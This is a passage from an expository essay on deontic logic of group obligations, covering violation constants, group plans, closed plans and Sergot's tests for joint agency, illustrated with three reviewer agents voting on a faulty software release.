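3. Since □ means "at every profile", this gives (G)p ↔ □(Opt_G → p).

If V_G is the negation of Opt_G, the right-hand side is equivalent to □(¬p → V_G). Horty's kind of obligation therefore has an Anderson-style reduction, with a separate violation constant for each group. The dominance ranking determines where each constant is true, which Anderson and Frijters leave open.

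The rescue with two overlapping pairs shows why the constants have to be separate. At least one pair fails whatever Bob does, so a single S that was true whenever any group had failed would be true in every profile. Then □(¬p → S) would be true for every p, and everything would be obligatory. With separate constants, each pair can avoid its own violation, though not both at once.

### Computing a group's violation from its members'

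Suppose the company knows only which reviewers broke their individual obligations. It might hope to work out from this whether the trio broke its own. Two simple rules give the wrong answer in some profiles:

| Profile | Members in violation | "Some member violated" | "All members violated" | Trio in violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | true | true | yes |
| 2 | a, b | true | false | yes |
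| 5 | a | true | false | no |
| 8 | none | false | false | no |

The first rule fails in profile 5 and the second in profile 2. "At least two members violated" is correct in every profile, but only because the company ships a release on two approvals. If one approval were enough, the correct rule would be "some member violated", and if all three were required, it would be "all members violated". Each reviewer ought to block under all three approval requirements, so the same individual violations can amount to a group violation at one company but not at another.

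In some games, such as the rescue that works only if Angela and Bob use the same method, no such rule exists. Both actions are optimal for each agent there, so Opt_Angela and Opt_Bob are true in all four profiles. But the pair's constant is true only when their methods match. A truth-functional combination of the individual constants, such as "both are true" or "at least one is false", depends only on their truth values, so it has the same value in all four profiles and cannot match the pair's constant.

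The problem remains even if we add statements about what agents see to. Suppose that on a second beach, the rescue works only if Angela and Bob use different methods. Let p be "they use the same method". The available actions are the same on both beaches, p is true in the same profiles, and both individual constants are always true. So any statement built from p, the individual constants and the "sees to it" operators, including those for groups, has the same truth value on both beaches. Yet the pair ought to see to it that p on the first beach and that not-p on the second.

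### What each language can express

Logicians compare the expressive power of languages like these by checking whether every statement in one has an equivalent in the other. A language for group obligations can contain "deontic admissibility" constants such as Opt_G, "sees to it" operators and "ought" operators. It can have each of these three kinds of symbol for all groups, for individuals only, or not at all, which makes 27 languages. Some are equally expressive, so there are 18 different levels of expressive power.

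Adding "ought" operators to a language with the constants for all groups does not make it more expressive, because □(Opt_G → p) already expresses what G ought to do. But a language with only "sees to it" and "ought" operators, even for every group, cannot always express that a single agent has done what it ought. In a model where every basic statement is false at every profile and only some of a's actions are optimal, each formula built with those operators has the same truth value at every profile, while Opt_a is true at some profiles and false at others. An "ought" operator expresses what an agent must do, while the constant expresses that the agent has done it, which is what we need for judging a past vote.

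Group agency cannot be defined from individual agency either. One proof compares profile 1 of the reviewers' vote with a rescue in which Angela and Bob use matching methods while a bystander with only one option looks on. Let p be "the release ships" in the vote and "the methods match" in the rescue. No individual in either game can guarantee p or guarantee not-p, so the same statements about what individuals see to are true in both cases. But a and c together see to it that p in the vote, while Angela and the bystander do not in the rescue, because Bob could have used the other method.

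In *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) rule out even a weaker kind of translation, one that holds only under a background condition stated in a language about individuals. They prove that for any group of at least two agents, a language with necessity, individual agency and individual constants has no translation of Opt_G under any non-contradictory condition stated in that language. If only one profile is ideal, for example, a group violates its obligation exactly when some member violates its own, but the language cannot state such a condition.

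Their proof changes a game without changing anything that the individual language can express. To adapt it to the constructed example, suppose that each reviewer votes on a green or a blue form, and that the policy now also forbids mixed colours. A reviewer who doesn't know the others' colours has no reason to prefer either, so each still ought to block and may use either form. If all three block but their forms differ in colour, each meets its individual obligation but the trio violates its group obligation. In the original game, three votes to block would have met the group obligation.

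A similar change makes mixed colours acceptable whatever the votes, which turns a violation by the trio into a success. Individual statements that do not mention colour keep their truth values under both changes, while the truth value of Opt_G changes. Opt_G therefore cannot be translated into such statements.

*Conditional Expressivity and Collective Deontic Admissibility*, by Van De Putte, Duijf and Tamminga, strengthens the result. The trio's constant cannot be translated in this way even into a language with constants for the pairs. For example, the policy could forbid an odd number of green forms. No pair can settle whether the number is odd, since that depends on the third reviewer, so this change to the policy affects the trio's constant but not the pairs'. In general, G's constant can be translated under some condition into a language that lacks it only if that language has a constant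 for a larger group containing G. The two groups are linked because if every joint action of the larger group is optimal, so is every joint action of G.

Despite these results, the company can still work out whether the trio violated its obligation. It can compute every constant directly from the complete votes, the shipping rule and, if they matter, the colours. Duijf and colleagues also accept that a different language about individuals might allow a translation. They rule out a general method that derives group violations from individual violations and the other facts their language can express. The company should therefore keep the votes, and not just a list of reviewers who broke their individual obligations.

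### Is the definition circular?

Anderson's definition of obligation is circular if S means that someone has broken an obligation. Frijters accepts that the same problem arises when Qa is read as "a fulfils all its obligations", and adds that even "a is a good person" may be an implicitly deontic notion.

Anderson offered other readings of S, including that a sanction is applicable. If this means that someone deserves a sanction, it still seems to presuppose a norm. If it means that someone is actually punished, the definition wrongly implies that there is no obligation whenever a violator could possibly escape punishment, since □ covers every possible world.

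Another option is to use words for good and bad. Lokhorst's *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (2008) describes Anderson's 1967 system, in which the constant stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". Lokhorst's *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (2006) starts from "the good thing" instead and defines the obligatory as what the good thing implies. This avoids the circle only if we can explain what is good without relying on what is obligatory, which is a question for moral philosophy rather than logic.

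The objection is easier to answer for the group version, because Opt_G depends only on the available actions and on the function d, which marks some profiles as ideal. This function is normative, since someone has to decide that faulty releases should not ship. But they can decide this without referring to any agent's duties, and the obligations of all seven groups of reviewers then follow by calculation. The reduction therefore explains who ought to do what in terms of a standard for outcomes, but not where that standard comes from. The translation theorems hold in any case, since they concern only which formulas are provable.

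### The paradoxes of standard deontic logic

The reduction has the same theorems as standard deontic logic, including the unwelcome ones. Two rules cause much of the trouble: every logical truth is obligatory, and so is everything that follows from something obligatory. The first rule has an even stranger counterpart in the group version, where anything true in every profile is obligatory for every group. The fault is present in all eight profiles, so □(Opt_G → the release is faulty) is true for every group G, and the group version implies that every group of reviewers ought to see to it that the release is faulty.

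Anderson's remedy was to apply obligation only to statements that could be either true or false. Tamminga and Hindriks similarly define "deliberately ought to see to it that", with the same restriction as "deliberately sees to it". This variant removes the obligation concerning the fault, but an obligation to ensure two things no longer always includes an obligation to ensure each. Reviewer a still has an obligation to ensure that "the release is faulty and a blocks", since that statement is false in some profiles, but it has no obligation to ensure that the release is faulty.

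Anderson's 1967 system changes the conditional instead. It defines "it is obligatory that A" as ¬A → V, where V is the violation constant and the arrow stands for relevant implication, which requires a connection in content between its two sides. The negation of a logical truth such as "it rains or it does not rain" may have no connection to a violation, so that logical truth is no longer automatically obligatory. However, a duty to mail a letter still implies a duty to mail it or burn it, as in Ross's paradox. "Neither mailed nor burned" relevantly implies "not mailed", so if "not mailed" implies a violation, "neither mailed nor burned" also implies one.

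A more convincing reply to Ross distinguishes necessary from sufficient conditions. Suppose that reviewer a can also delete the test report, which doesn't affect whether a profile is ideal. Since a ought to block, it follows that a ought to block or delete the report. If a approves the release and deletes the report, "a blocks or deletes the report" is true, but so is V_a. The derived obligation, □(Opt_a → a blocks or deletes the report), gives only a necessary condition for avoiding a violation. It seems absurd because we misread it as the false claim that deleting the report is sufficient, □(a deletes the report → Opt_a).

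This reply makes the inference harmless for judging past conduct, but not for giving instructions. Anyone told to block the release or delete the report would reasonably think that doing either is enough. The company should therefore tell agent a to block, and judge a's vote by whether Opt_a is true rather than by whether a satisfied some weaker obligation that follows from it.

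## From a group's obligation to its members' duties

Reviewer a needs only an instruction to block to know what it ought to do on its own. The trio's obligation is harder to turn into instructions, because it leaves open which reviewer, if any, may approve. To act on it, the reviewers need a division of labour that gives each a part.

### Plans and member obligations

*Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (Tamminga and Duijf, 2017) studies groups whose members design a plan together and adopt it publicly. Tamminga and Hindriks build their account of members' duties on this idea. A group plan is a non-empty set of the group's optimal joint actions, those that no other joint action dominates. By adopting the plan, the members agree to perform one of the joint actions in it. Each member then has a member obligation, which it fulfils by doing its part of at least one of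 these actions.

The account assumes that the members can communicate beforehand, that all of them adopt the plan, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The members can then act simultaneously, without first seeing what the others do, as the reviewers must when they vote. Tamminga and Hindriks also assume the moral premise, which the logic does not prove, that members who adopt a plan for a morally significant outcome are obliged to contribute to it.

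An agent can meet its individual obligation, which it has regardless of the groups it belongs to, and still break its member obligation. Suppose Angela and Bob have agreed to swim in the rescue that works only if they both use the same method. Swimming and taking the dinghy are both optimal for Angela on her own, so she meets her individual obligation if she takes the dinghy. But she breaks her member obligation, and if Bob swims as agreed, the person drowns.

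A member can also meet her member obligation without meeting her individual one. In the rescue where Angela can save the person by swimming and Bob can do so by using the boat, each without the other's help, Angela's only optimal action is to swim. If they agree that Bob will go and she will stay ashore, she meets her member obligation by staying but breaks her individual one.

The reviewers can face the same conflict. Suppose they adopt a plan that contains only profile 5, in which a approves and the other two block. Reviewer a then has a member obligation to approve and an individual obligation to block. Tamminga and Hindriks allow either kind of obligation to outweigh the other. They connect this with David Copp's view that a member obligation is pro tanto, meaning a weightier duty can override it. For example, if Angela can see that Bob has not moved towards the boat, their agreement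 is a poor reason for her to stay ashore.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* focuses on such cases. It argues that we cannot tell when a group's obligation creates obligations for its members until we know what members should do if they cannot do their part because others will not do theirs. On this account, a reasonable belief that the others will not act is not enough. The plan-based definition does not cover this situation because it uses only the plan to determine each member's part.

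### Closed plans

Some plans can fail even if everyone follows them. Suppose Angela and Bob agree to rescue a drowning person by either both swimming or both taking the dinghy. If she swims while he takes the dinghy, each has done their part of one of the joint actions the plan allows, but the person drowns.

A closed plan rules this out. Let B be a plan for group G. For a joint action x in B, let x_i be member i's part and x_−i the parts of the other members. Then

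B is closed if, for all x and y in B and every member i of G, the joint action (x_i, y_−i) is also in B.

A plan is closed if swapping one member's part in any of its joint actions for the same member's part in another always gives a joint action that is also in the plan. Tamminga and Hindriks trace this condition to John Nash, who called it interchangeability in 1951. Equivalently, a closed plan can be written as a separate list of permitted actions for each member, with every member free to choose anything on its own list.

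If every member fulfils its member obligation under a closed plan, the group fulfils its group obligation. The proof goes through the members one at a time:

1. Number the members from 1 to n. Each has done its part of some joint action in B, though perhaps of a different one in each case.
2. Start with the joint action that contains what member 1 did. Replace member 2's part with what member 2 did. Since B is closed, the result is in B.
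3. Do the same for members 3 to n. The result stays in B at every step, and after the last step it is exactly what the group did.
4. B contains only optimal joint actions, so the group performed an optimal joint action and fulfilled its obligation.

The contrapositive of the theorem is the useful form for assigning blame. If a group with a closed plan fails, at least one member has broken its member obligation.

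In the constructed example, suppose the reviewers adopt the plan "at most one of us approves". This plan restates the trio's obligation and contains all four ideal profiles, but it is not closed. Profiles 5 and 6 are in the plan, and combining a's approval from profile 5 with b's approval from profile 6 gives profile 2, in which the release ships. Each reviewer approves in some of the plan's joint actions and blocks in others, so no reviewer can break the plan, even if all three approve and the release ships.

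The plan "a and b block, c is free" contains only profiles 7 and 8. It is closed because only c's vote varies and the plan includes both of c's possible votes. If all three reviewers approve, a and b are in breach and c is not.

The four ideal profiles can form 15 plans, of which seven are closed. Four of the closed plans contain a single profile, and each of the remaining three leaves one reviewer free while the other two block. No closed plan can leave two reviewers free, since both might approve. The next table compares four plans in three profiles where the release ships.

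| Plan | Closed? | In breach if all approve | In breach if only a and b approve | In breach if only b and c approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one approves | no | none | none | none |
| a and b block, c is free | yes | a, b | a, b | b |
| b and c block, a is free | yes | b, c | b | b, c |
| All block | yes | a, b, c | a, b | b, c |

The trio has the same obligation in every row, and the votes are the same within each column, yet the reviewers in breach differ. Which members failed to do their part depends on the adopted plan, not on the group's obligation. To use this rule, a company has to record the plan as well as the votes.

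Under "a and b block, c is free", reviewer c breaks no member obligation if it approves, but it still breaks its individual obligation to block. That individual obligation treats the votes of a and b as open. If c can take it for granted that a and b will block, its own vote makes no difference, and blocking no longer dominates approving. Tamminga and Duijf study how the public adoption of a plan changes the context in which each agent decides. The strength of the plan as a defence for approving depends on how far c could rely on a and b. If c had learned before the vote that a was malfunctioning, the defence would be weak.

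### How a group with a plan can fail

Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish three ways in which a group that has adopted a plan can still fail. Each can happen when all three reviewers approve:

| Plan | Closed? | Who broke the plan | Would following it have guaranteed success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one approves | no | nobody | no |
| c blocks, exactly one of a and b approves | no | c | no |
| a and b block, c is free | yes | a, b | yes |

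The middle row is the easiest to misjudge because only reviewer c broke its member obligation, yet that breach does not explain the failure. If c had blocked, all three would have kept to the plan, and the approvals of a and b would still have shipped the release. Under the closed plan in the last row, the release would not have shipped if every member had done its part. The company should therefore check whether the plan was closed before it looks for the member who broke it.

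If the plan was not closed, the reviewers may be at fault for adopting it, since Tamminga and Hindriks consider it irrational to adopt a plan that does not solve the members' coordination problem. A model of the vote alone cannot represent that fault, because the reviewers adopted the plan before the vote. If they adopted no plan, they have no member obligations. Without a plan, Angela and Bob could fail together in the same-method rescue without either breaking any obligation. This is one form of responsibility gap, a bad outcome for which no individual counts as responsible.

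### Blame through allocated tasks

Companies often assign tasks to agents instead of waiting for them to agree on a plan. Dynamic deontic logic, which describes what is true after an action, can represent these assignments. It applies Anderson's definition of obligation to actions, so an agent is obliged to do something if every way of not doing it leads to a violation. A plan assigns each action to a role, and a separate list shows which agent fills which role, so together they determine each agent's tasks. Carrying out the plan must guarantee the intended result. If each agent has one definite action to perform and the result does not come about, then some agent has not done its part.

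Suppose the company assigns a security check to agent a, which delegates it to reviewer c, as a's role allows, and c skips it. In this logic, c is causally responsible for the violation because skipping the check made the violation certain and doing the check would not have. Reviewer c is blameworthy only if it also knew this, so it is not to blame if the message about its new task never arrived. Accountability depends on the original allocation, so a is accountable for the check and c is not, even if c is to blame.

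This approach uses information that the vote alone does not contain: who delegated what, who informed whom, and who knew about a task. But it requires the organisation to have settled these matters, so the less organised a group is, the harder it is to say which member was responsible for what.

### Who has joined the plan?

A plan obligates only the agents who have adopted it, and silence differs from refusal. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) model this difference geometrically in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*. A point represents one agent's commitments, a line joins two agents who are committed to each other, and a filled triangle joins three. In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If Carla declines, she is committed to not coming. If she never replies, she has no joint commitment either way, and the model leaves her out of the figure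 that joins Alex and Baldo.

Their operator D_G p means that the members of G are jointly committed to p. It is true in a figure if every member of G belongs to that figure and p is true in every figure that contains the same points for those members. A pair can be jointly committed to something that neither member is committed to alone. But if each pair of the three friends separately agrees to attend, the result is three lines without a filled triangle, and the three have no commitment as a group.

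Suppose reviewer a proposes that all three reviewers block, b accepts, and c never replies. Then a and b have a joint commitment as a pair, but c has not joined, so it has no member obligation. If c had replied that it would approve instead of blocking, it would still have no obligation under the plan, but its reply would have warned the others. A log that records only acceptances would look the same in both cases.

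The logic also has an extension for actions by which agents make or change commitments. Its basic operator is less suited to judging a broken commitment, because D_G p implies p. A group counts as jointly committed to p only if its members have arranged their choices so that p holds. If a and b had agreed to block and then approved, D_{a,b} could not hold for their blocking in the resulting state. The company would have to compare the earlier commitment with the later votes to find the breach. The logic also does not rank outcomes, so it can represent a joint commitment to ship the faulty release as easily as one to stop it.

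### Must a wrong group act contain a wrong individual act?

The philosopher Frank Jackson used an informal counterexample to reject the principle that if a group act is wrong, at least one of the individual acts that make it up is wrong. Tamminga and Hindriks reply that his example relies on several kinds of obligation without separating them, and that the principle may hold for one kind and fail for another.

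The same-method rescue shows that Jackson was right to reject the principle if a "wrong" individual act means one that breaks an individual obligation. If it means one that breaks a member obligation, the principle holds for every group with a closed plan, by the theorem above, but fails for plans that are not closed.

Jackson accepted the principle that if a group performs a right act, each individual act in it is right. Tamminga and Hindriks deny that this holds for member obligations. Suppose Angela and Bob agree to swim, but both take the dinghy. They save the person, so the pair fulfils its obligation, but neither does what they agreed to do. Horty's orthodox ought, which takes Bob's choice as given, supports Jackson here, so the disagreement is partly about which "ought" the principle concerns.

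These cases also bear on whether group obligations reduce to the obligations of individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks treat a group as just a set of individuals, but they deny that a statement about a group's obligation is equivalent to a series of statements about its members' obligations. The rescues show that group obligations are not equivalent to individual obligations. Member obligations come closer to being equivalent, but a group can succeed while its members break their member obligations, and it can fail while they all keep them if the plan is not closed.

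An individualist could point out that member obligations are still obligations of individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks answer that the group's obligation comes first, because members work out their parts from what the group ought to do. This is a good reason not to treat member obligations as an independent foundation for group obligations. But it doesn't support the idea that groups exist over and above their members, since the group's optimal joint actions are combinations of individual actions.

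### Can an unorganised group have a duty?

Horty's definition gives obligations to any set of agents, and so does the theory of group plans. Stephanie Collins holds instead that only something that can make decisions can have a duty, because the function of a duty is to guide decisions. A company can have duties because it has a procedure for making decisions, which strangers on a beach lack. Each stranger may have a duty to respond to what the others do, with the aim of saving a drowning swimmer, but for Collins "they ought to rescue the swimmer" is only shorthand for those individual duties.

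She argues that the best explanation for why adults have duties but babies, dogs and tables do not is that only the adults can make decisions. But babies and dogs also fail to respond to moral reasons, which would explain their lack of duties equally well, so her argument is not conclusive. People on a beach can respond to moral reasons, and each can think about what they should do together, even if the group has no procedure for deciding.

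*Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2020) describes two other ways to defend such duties. Some philosophers argue that a group can have the capabilities obligations require without being an agent. Others understand a group's obligation in terms of moral demands on its individual members.

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson deny Collins's premise that only a single agent can bear an obligation. In their main example, two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, reach a burning building where one child is trapped in room one and two are trapped in room two. The neighbours cannot communicate, and they can rescue whoever is in a room only if both go there. The table gives the number of children saved.

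| | Benny goes to room one | Benny goes to room two |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to room one | 1 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to room two | 0 | 2 |

It seems obvious that they ought to save the two children. But if Agnetha asks only what she herself ought to do, the answer depends on where Benny goes, and his answer depends on where she goes. Neither room dominates the other. (If we counted only the rescue of two children as ideal and gave all other results the value 0, room two would dominate. The difficulty comes from giving some value to saving one child.)

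Blomberg and Petersson object to the possible reply that Agnetha should treat Benny's two options as equally likely. On that assumption, room two has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and room one has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But if Benny reasons in the same way and Agnetha knows it, they argue, she must think him more likely to choose room two, which contradicts the equal probabilities she started with. Collins also relies on each agent growing more confident that the other will choose the better option. Blomberg and Petersson accept that people may reason like this over time, but doubt that it is rational.

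Their own solution is team reasoning. Each neighbour first asks "What ought we to do?", finds that the best joint action is for both to go to room two, and then does his or her part of it. On their account, several agents have an obligation together to do something if and only if

- doing it would bring about the morally best available outcome;
- they are able to do it together in the circumstances;
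- each of them is able, in the circumstances, to see the situation from the group's perspective, to reason about what the group ought to do, and to identify this action as an option.

The last condition excludes many of the sets that Horty's definition includes. For example, the group made up of reviewers a and b and the scheduling agent would have no obligation if nothing in the scheduler's situation could lead it to see the release as a matter for that group. The condition also makes the theory harder to apply to software, because someone would have to find out whether each reviewer can reason in this way, which a table of votes does not show.

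Blomberg and Petersson think that people cannot simply choose to take the group's perspective, since features of the situation trigger it. They suggest that we can still blame someone for not taking it, just as we can blame someone for forgetting a promise even though nobody directly chooses what to remember.

Blomberg and Petersson also deny that a group's obligation implies that its members have obligations to contribute. Anne Schwenkenbecher agrees that the neighbours have an obligation together, but holds that each must then also have an obligation to reason as a member of the group. If Blomberg and Petersson are right, the trio's failure to stop the release does not by itself show that any reviewer failed in a duty to contribute, though an adopted plan can create such duties.

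The dispute affects the verdict most when nobody expects the others to cooperate. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other will not help. Collins's duties of responsiveness would then require nothing of either, and Blomberg and Petersson object that this would excuse both. Collins replies that people can rarely rule out persuading the others. But the reviewers vote without contact, so they cannot persuade each other. If each knew that the other two would approve regardless, none would have anything to respond to. On the team-reasoning account, the three would still have violated an obligation together, provided each could ask what they ought to do as a group.

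## Which members were needed to bring the outcome about

Under the plain "sees to it" operator, if a group sees to an outcome, so does every larger group that contains it. In profile 2, reviewers a and b approve and c blocks, yet the group of a, b and c still counts as seeing to the outcome. Working out who was responsible therefore requires a way to leave out members that made no difference.

### Strict joint agency

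*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) discusses the problem using characters from *The Three Musketeers*. Athos, Porthos, Aramis and d'Artagnan scrape together nine or ten pistoles. If the choices of the first three were enough to guarantee the money, d'Artagnan was inessential, even though all four saw to it in the plain sense. In general, member i is essential to group G's seeing to it that p if [G]p is true but becomes false when we remove i from G. A group strictly sees to it that p if every member is essential in this sense.

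A group is minimal if its actions guarantee p but no smaller part's actions do. We can check this by removing each member separately and seeing whether the rest still guarantee p. If some smaller part guarantees p, the group will still guarantee p after we remove any one member outside that part, because adding agents never removes a guarantee. A group of ten therefore needs ten checks, rather than one for each of its more than a thousand parts.

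By definition, a group G strictly sees to it that p only if no smaller part of G sees to it that p. Belnap and Perloff prove that such a group also sees to it that every one of its members is essential. This isn't obvious, because it requires the group to see to a negative condition. It holds for action profiles because whether a part of G guarantees p depends only on what that part does, and fixing the actions of all of G fixes the actions of every part.

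Strict agency is often the wrong notion for stating an obligation. Belnap and Perloff find it plausible that the Queen's ladies-in-waiting can obey her order to fetch her diamond tags from the Louvre even if one of them turns out to be inessential. The strict reading also gives bad results for advice and prohibitions. Suppose M. de Tréville advises the four friends not to spend more than 6,000 livres in total, and Porthos spends more than that by himself. The four have not strictly overspent, because Porthos's choice was enough without the others', so they would count as having followed advice against strict overspending.

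The three reviewers as a group never strictly see to it that the faulty release ships, because two approvals are always enough to ship it. A policy that forbade the group only from strictly seeing to it would therefore forbid nothing. The company should state the group's obligation in the plain sense, then use the strict sense afterwards to find which members were needed.

### Two tests for a group

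Strict agency doesn't require a shared intention. Sergot (2008) makes this explicit in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, where agents can be people, robots or simple devices, and may not know that the others exist. In one of his examples, a vase stands on a table with an agent at each end. If one agent lifts its end and the other doesn't, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks.

| | b lifts | b does not lift |
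|---|---|---|
| a lifts | vase stays | vase falls |
| a does not lift | vase falls | vase stays |

Suppose that a lifts and b does not. Neither agent's action guarantees the fall, because the other agent could have done the same, but their actions together do. Suppose there is also a third agent, c, that cannot affect the table, the vase or the other two agents. The three agents together also guarantee the fall, but Sergot holds that c "had nothing to do with it".

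He settles on two tests that exclude c. A group G satisfies Δ for an outcome p if

- G's actions guarantee p;
- the actions of no proper part of G guarantee p;
- p was avoidable, meaning that it is false in some possible profile.

The third condition rules out responsibility for things that no agent could have changed. "The release is faulty" is true in all eight profiles, so no group of reviewers satisfies Δ for it. In the vase case, only {a, b} satisfies Δ. Sergot later identified this test with strict joint agency.

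A group G satisfies Γ for p if

- G's actions guarantee p;
- for each member i of G, the actions of all the other agents, inside and outside G, do not guarantee p.

The tests differ in what remains when we remove a member. With N for the set of all agents, and for any group with at least one member, they are

Δ: [G]p is true, and [G without i]p is false for each i in G.

Γ: [G]p is true, and [N without i]p is false for each i in G.

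Under Γ, the outcome might have been different if any one member had acted differently while everyone else acted as they did. Every group that satisfies Γ also satisfies Δ, because if everyone except i could not guarantee p, the other members of G could not either.

At most one group can satisfy Γ for a given outcome. Sergot's proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that two different groups, G and H, both satisfy Γ for p. At least one of them has a member that the other lacks, so let i be in G but not in H.
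2. H's actions guarantee p, since H satisfies Γ.
3. H is part of the set of all agents except i, so that larger set also guarantees p.
4. But i belongs to G, and G satisfies Γ, so the agents other than i do not guarantee p. This contradicts step 3.

The argument doesn't work for Δ, because there we remove i only from G, and H need not be part of what remains. So several groups can satisfy Δ at once, although none can contain another.

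Some group satisfies Γ exactly when only one group satisfies Δ. If G is the only minimal group, every group that guarantees p contains G, so the guarantee fails when any member of G is missing. Conversely, if G satisfies Γ, every group that guarantees p includes all of G's members, so no other group can be minimal.

### When more agents act than the outcome needs

The tests give different results when three agents push to keep a spring-loaded door shut and any two of them are strong enough. In Sergot's analysis, each of the three pairs satisfies Δ, but the trio does not, because it contains a pair that is enough. No group satisfies Γ, because if any one agent had stopped, the other two would have kept the door shut. With four agents pushing, all six pairs satisfy Δ and still no group satisfies Γ.

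Sergot also tried a test between the two, which adds to Δ the condition that the agents outside the group do not guarantee the outcome alone. Every pair passes when three agents push, since the one remaining agent is too weak to hold the door, but every pair fails when four push, since the remaining two are strong enough. He rejects this test because nothing about a pair's contribution seems to justify the change.

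The reviewers' vote has the same structure as the door with three agents. The table covers both outcomes because we may also want to know who blocked a faulty release.

| Profile | Votes of a, b, c | Outcome | Groups that satisfy Δ | Group that satisfies Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve, approve, approve | ships | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | none |
| 2 | approve, approve, block | ships | {a, b} | {a, b} |
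| 5 | approve, block, block | stays back | {b, c} | {b, c} |
| 8 | block, block, block | stays back | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | none |

In profile 2, the approvals of a and b guarantee that the release ships. If we hold only the votes of a and c fixed, b could stop it by blocking, and so could a if we hold only the votes of b and c fixed. So {a, b} is the only minimal group, and it satisfies both tests. In profile 1, any two approvals are enough, so every pair is minimal and each reviewer is replaceable.

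Profile 1 therefore has no unique responsible group. If the company picked {a, b}, it would excuse c, which voted the same way. If it required a group to satisfy Γ, it would excuse everyone. Reviewers a and b would then be responsible if c blocked but not if c was careless too, which would be a strange defence. Belnap and Perloff point out that a group can be the only joint agent of an outcome without having seen to it that it is the only one. Profiles 1 and 2 illustrate this, because a and b approve in both, but whether they are the only minimal group depends on c.

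The shipping rule determines how much redundancy there is. Suppose all three reviewers approve:

| Approvals the company requires | Groups that satisfy Δ | Group that satisfies Γ |
|---|---|---|
| one | {a}, {b}, {c} | none |
| two | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | none |
| three | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |

Only a rule that requires unanimous approval guarantees a single answer whenever a faulty release ships. A company could adopt such a rule partly for this reason, but any one reviewer could then hold up a sound release. Under the existing rule, Γ helps identify the cases with a single answer, but it is a poor condition for blame.

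### Contributors and bystanders

Combining the minimal groups deals with redundancy better than choosing between them. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, calls an agent a contributor to an outcome if it belongs to at least one minimal group. All three reviewers contribute in profile 1, but only a and b do in profile 2.

This matches a legal test of causation known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. In profile 1, the release would ship without a's approval, but that approval is a necessary element of the sufficient set made up of a's and b's approvals. Sergot shows that the contributors are also the agents who belong to at least one of the smallest groups without which the remaining agents would not have guaranteed the outcome. In profile 1, these groups are again the three pairs, since removing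 any pair leaves only one approval, which isn't enough.

In the reviewers' game, the contributors to a faulty release are the reviewers who approved it. Those who belong to every minimal group are the ones who could have changed the result with their own vote: a and b in profile 2, and nobody in profile 1. Applied to a shipped release, the two simple rules for assigning responsibility therefore correspond to membership in some minimal group and membership in all of them. (The power to prevent an outcome also belongs to groups, and needs its own test.)

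An agent can do the same thing as a contributor without contributing. Sergot imagines a bomb that detonates only if an officer and one of her own technicians press their buttons at the same time. Officer a has technicians c and d, while officer b has only c. If a, b and d press, the only minimal group is {a, d}, because b's press has no effect without c's. If a, b and c press instead, the minimal groups are {a, c} and {b, c}. All three contribute, and technician c is the only one who belongs to both groups. Blaming everyone who pressed would ignore these differences, so the company can't simply equate contributing with approving if the agents in its system have different roles.

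Belnap and Perloff call an agent a mere bystander if it is not essential to any group that saw to the outcome. An inessential agent need not be a mere bystander. Suppose Bois-Robert makes sure that Richelieu knows of Buckingham's meeting with the Queen, and the Marquis de Beautru independently does the same. Each man is inessential because the other was enough, but neither is a mere bystander. Belnap and Perloff count only mere bystanders as "free riders", so the three careless reviewers of profile 1 are not free riders on each other's approvals.

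Bystanders are either potentially contributing or impotent. In one of his examples, the 2016 Brexit referendum, Sergot counts those who voted Leave and those who abstained as contributors to the Leave result. People who voted Remain did not contribute, but they could have used their votes differently, so they are potentially contributing bystanders. People with no right to vote are impotent bystanders.

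People who abstain can contribute to an outcome. In a constructed example, two people vote Leave, one votes Remain and two abstain, and Leave needs more votes than Remain to win. The two Leave votes do not guarantee the result, because either abstainer could have produced a tie by voting Remain. The only minimal group whose choices guarantee the result therefore contains both Leave voters and both abstainers. Similarly, if the software company shipped every release that fewer than two reviewers blocked, a reviewer that timed out without voting could contribute to shipping a faulty one.

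Reviewer c is a potentially contributing bystander in profile 2, because it blocked there but would have contributed in profile 1. The agent that schedules the weekly report is an impotent bystander, because it contributes in no profile. The company can identify impotent bystanders from the shipping rule before anyone votes, and excluding them removes most of the irrelevant groups that Horty's broad definition allows. The company also needs the log of votes to tell contributors from potentially contributing bystanders.

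These results depend on which options the model gives each agent. Suppose the company discovers that a configuration error made b approve everything, so approving was b's only option. Holding b's action fixed then adds nothing to any group's guarantee, so b never belongs to a minimal group. If all three approve, {a} and {c} are now the minimal groups, since either approval together with b's automatic one ships the release. If c blocks, a alone satisfies both Δ and Γ. The votes are the same as before, but a is now the only contributor instead of one of two. Whoever configured b may be responsible for the error, but that person appears in the calculation only if the model includes the earlier choice.

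### Causes, reactions and fault

Both tests can also count a reaction as a cause. Sergot's example is a person who may jump to their death from a high building and an onlooker who may scream, but only if the person jumps. If the model treats both actions as simultaneous, the person dies in every possible profile that includes a scream. The scream therefore "guarantees" the death, and the onlooker satisfies Δ alone. The same profiles would also describe an onlooker whose scream always startles the person into jumping, for whom this result seems reasonable. The model cannot distinguish the two cases because it specifies which actions can occur together, but not which one depends on the other.

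A similar mistake could easily happen in a software company. Suppose we add to the constructed example a monitoring agent that can file an incident report only after a faulty release has shipped. In a model with a single moment, this agent would count as having brought about the incident it reported. Sergot suggests dividing the story into successive moments. By the time the monitoring agent acts, the release has already shipped in every remaining history, so the outcome is no longer avoidable and the agent does not satisfy Δ. The company therefore needs to record what happened and in what order. Sergot concludes that his definitions express what we want when the agents' actions are causally independent. Copies of one model that always vote alike violate this condition in another way.

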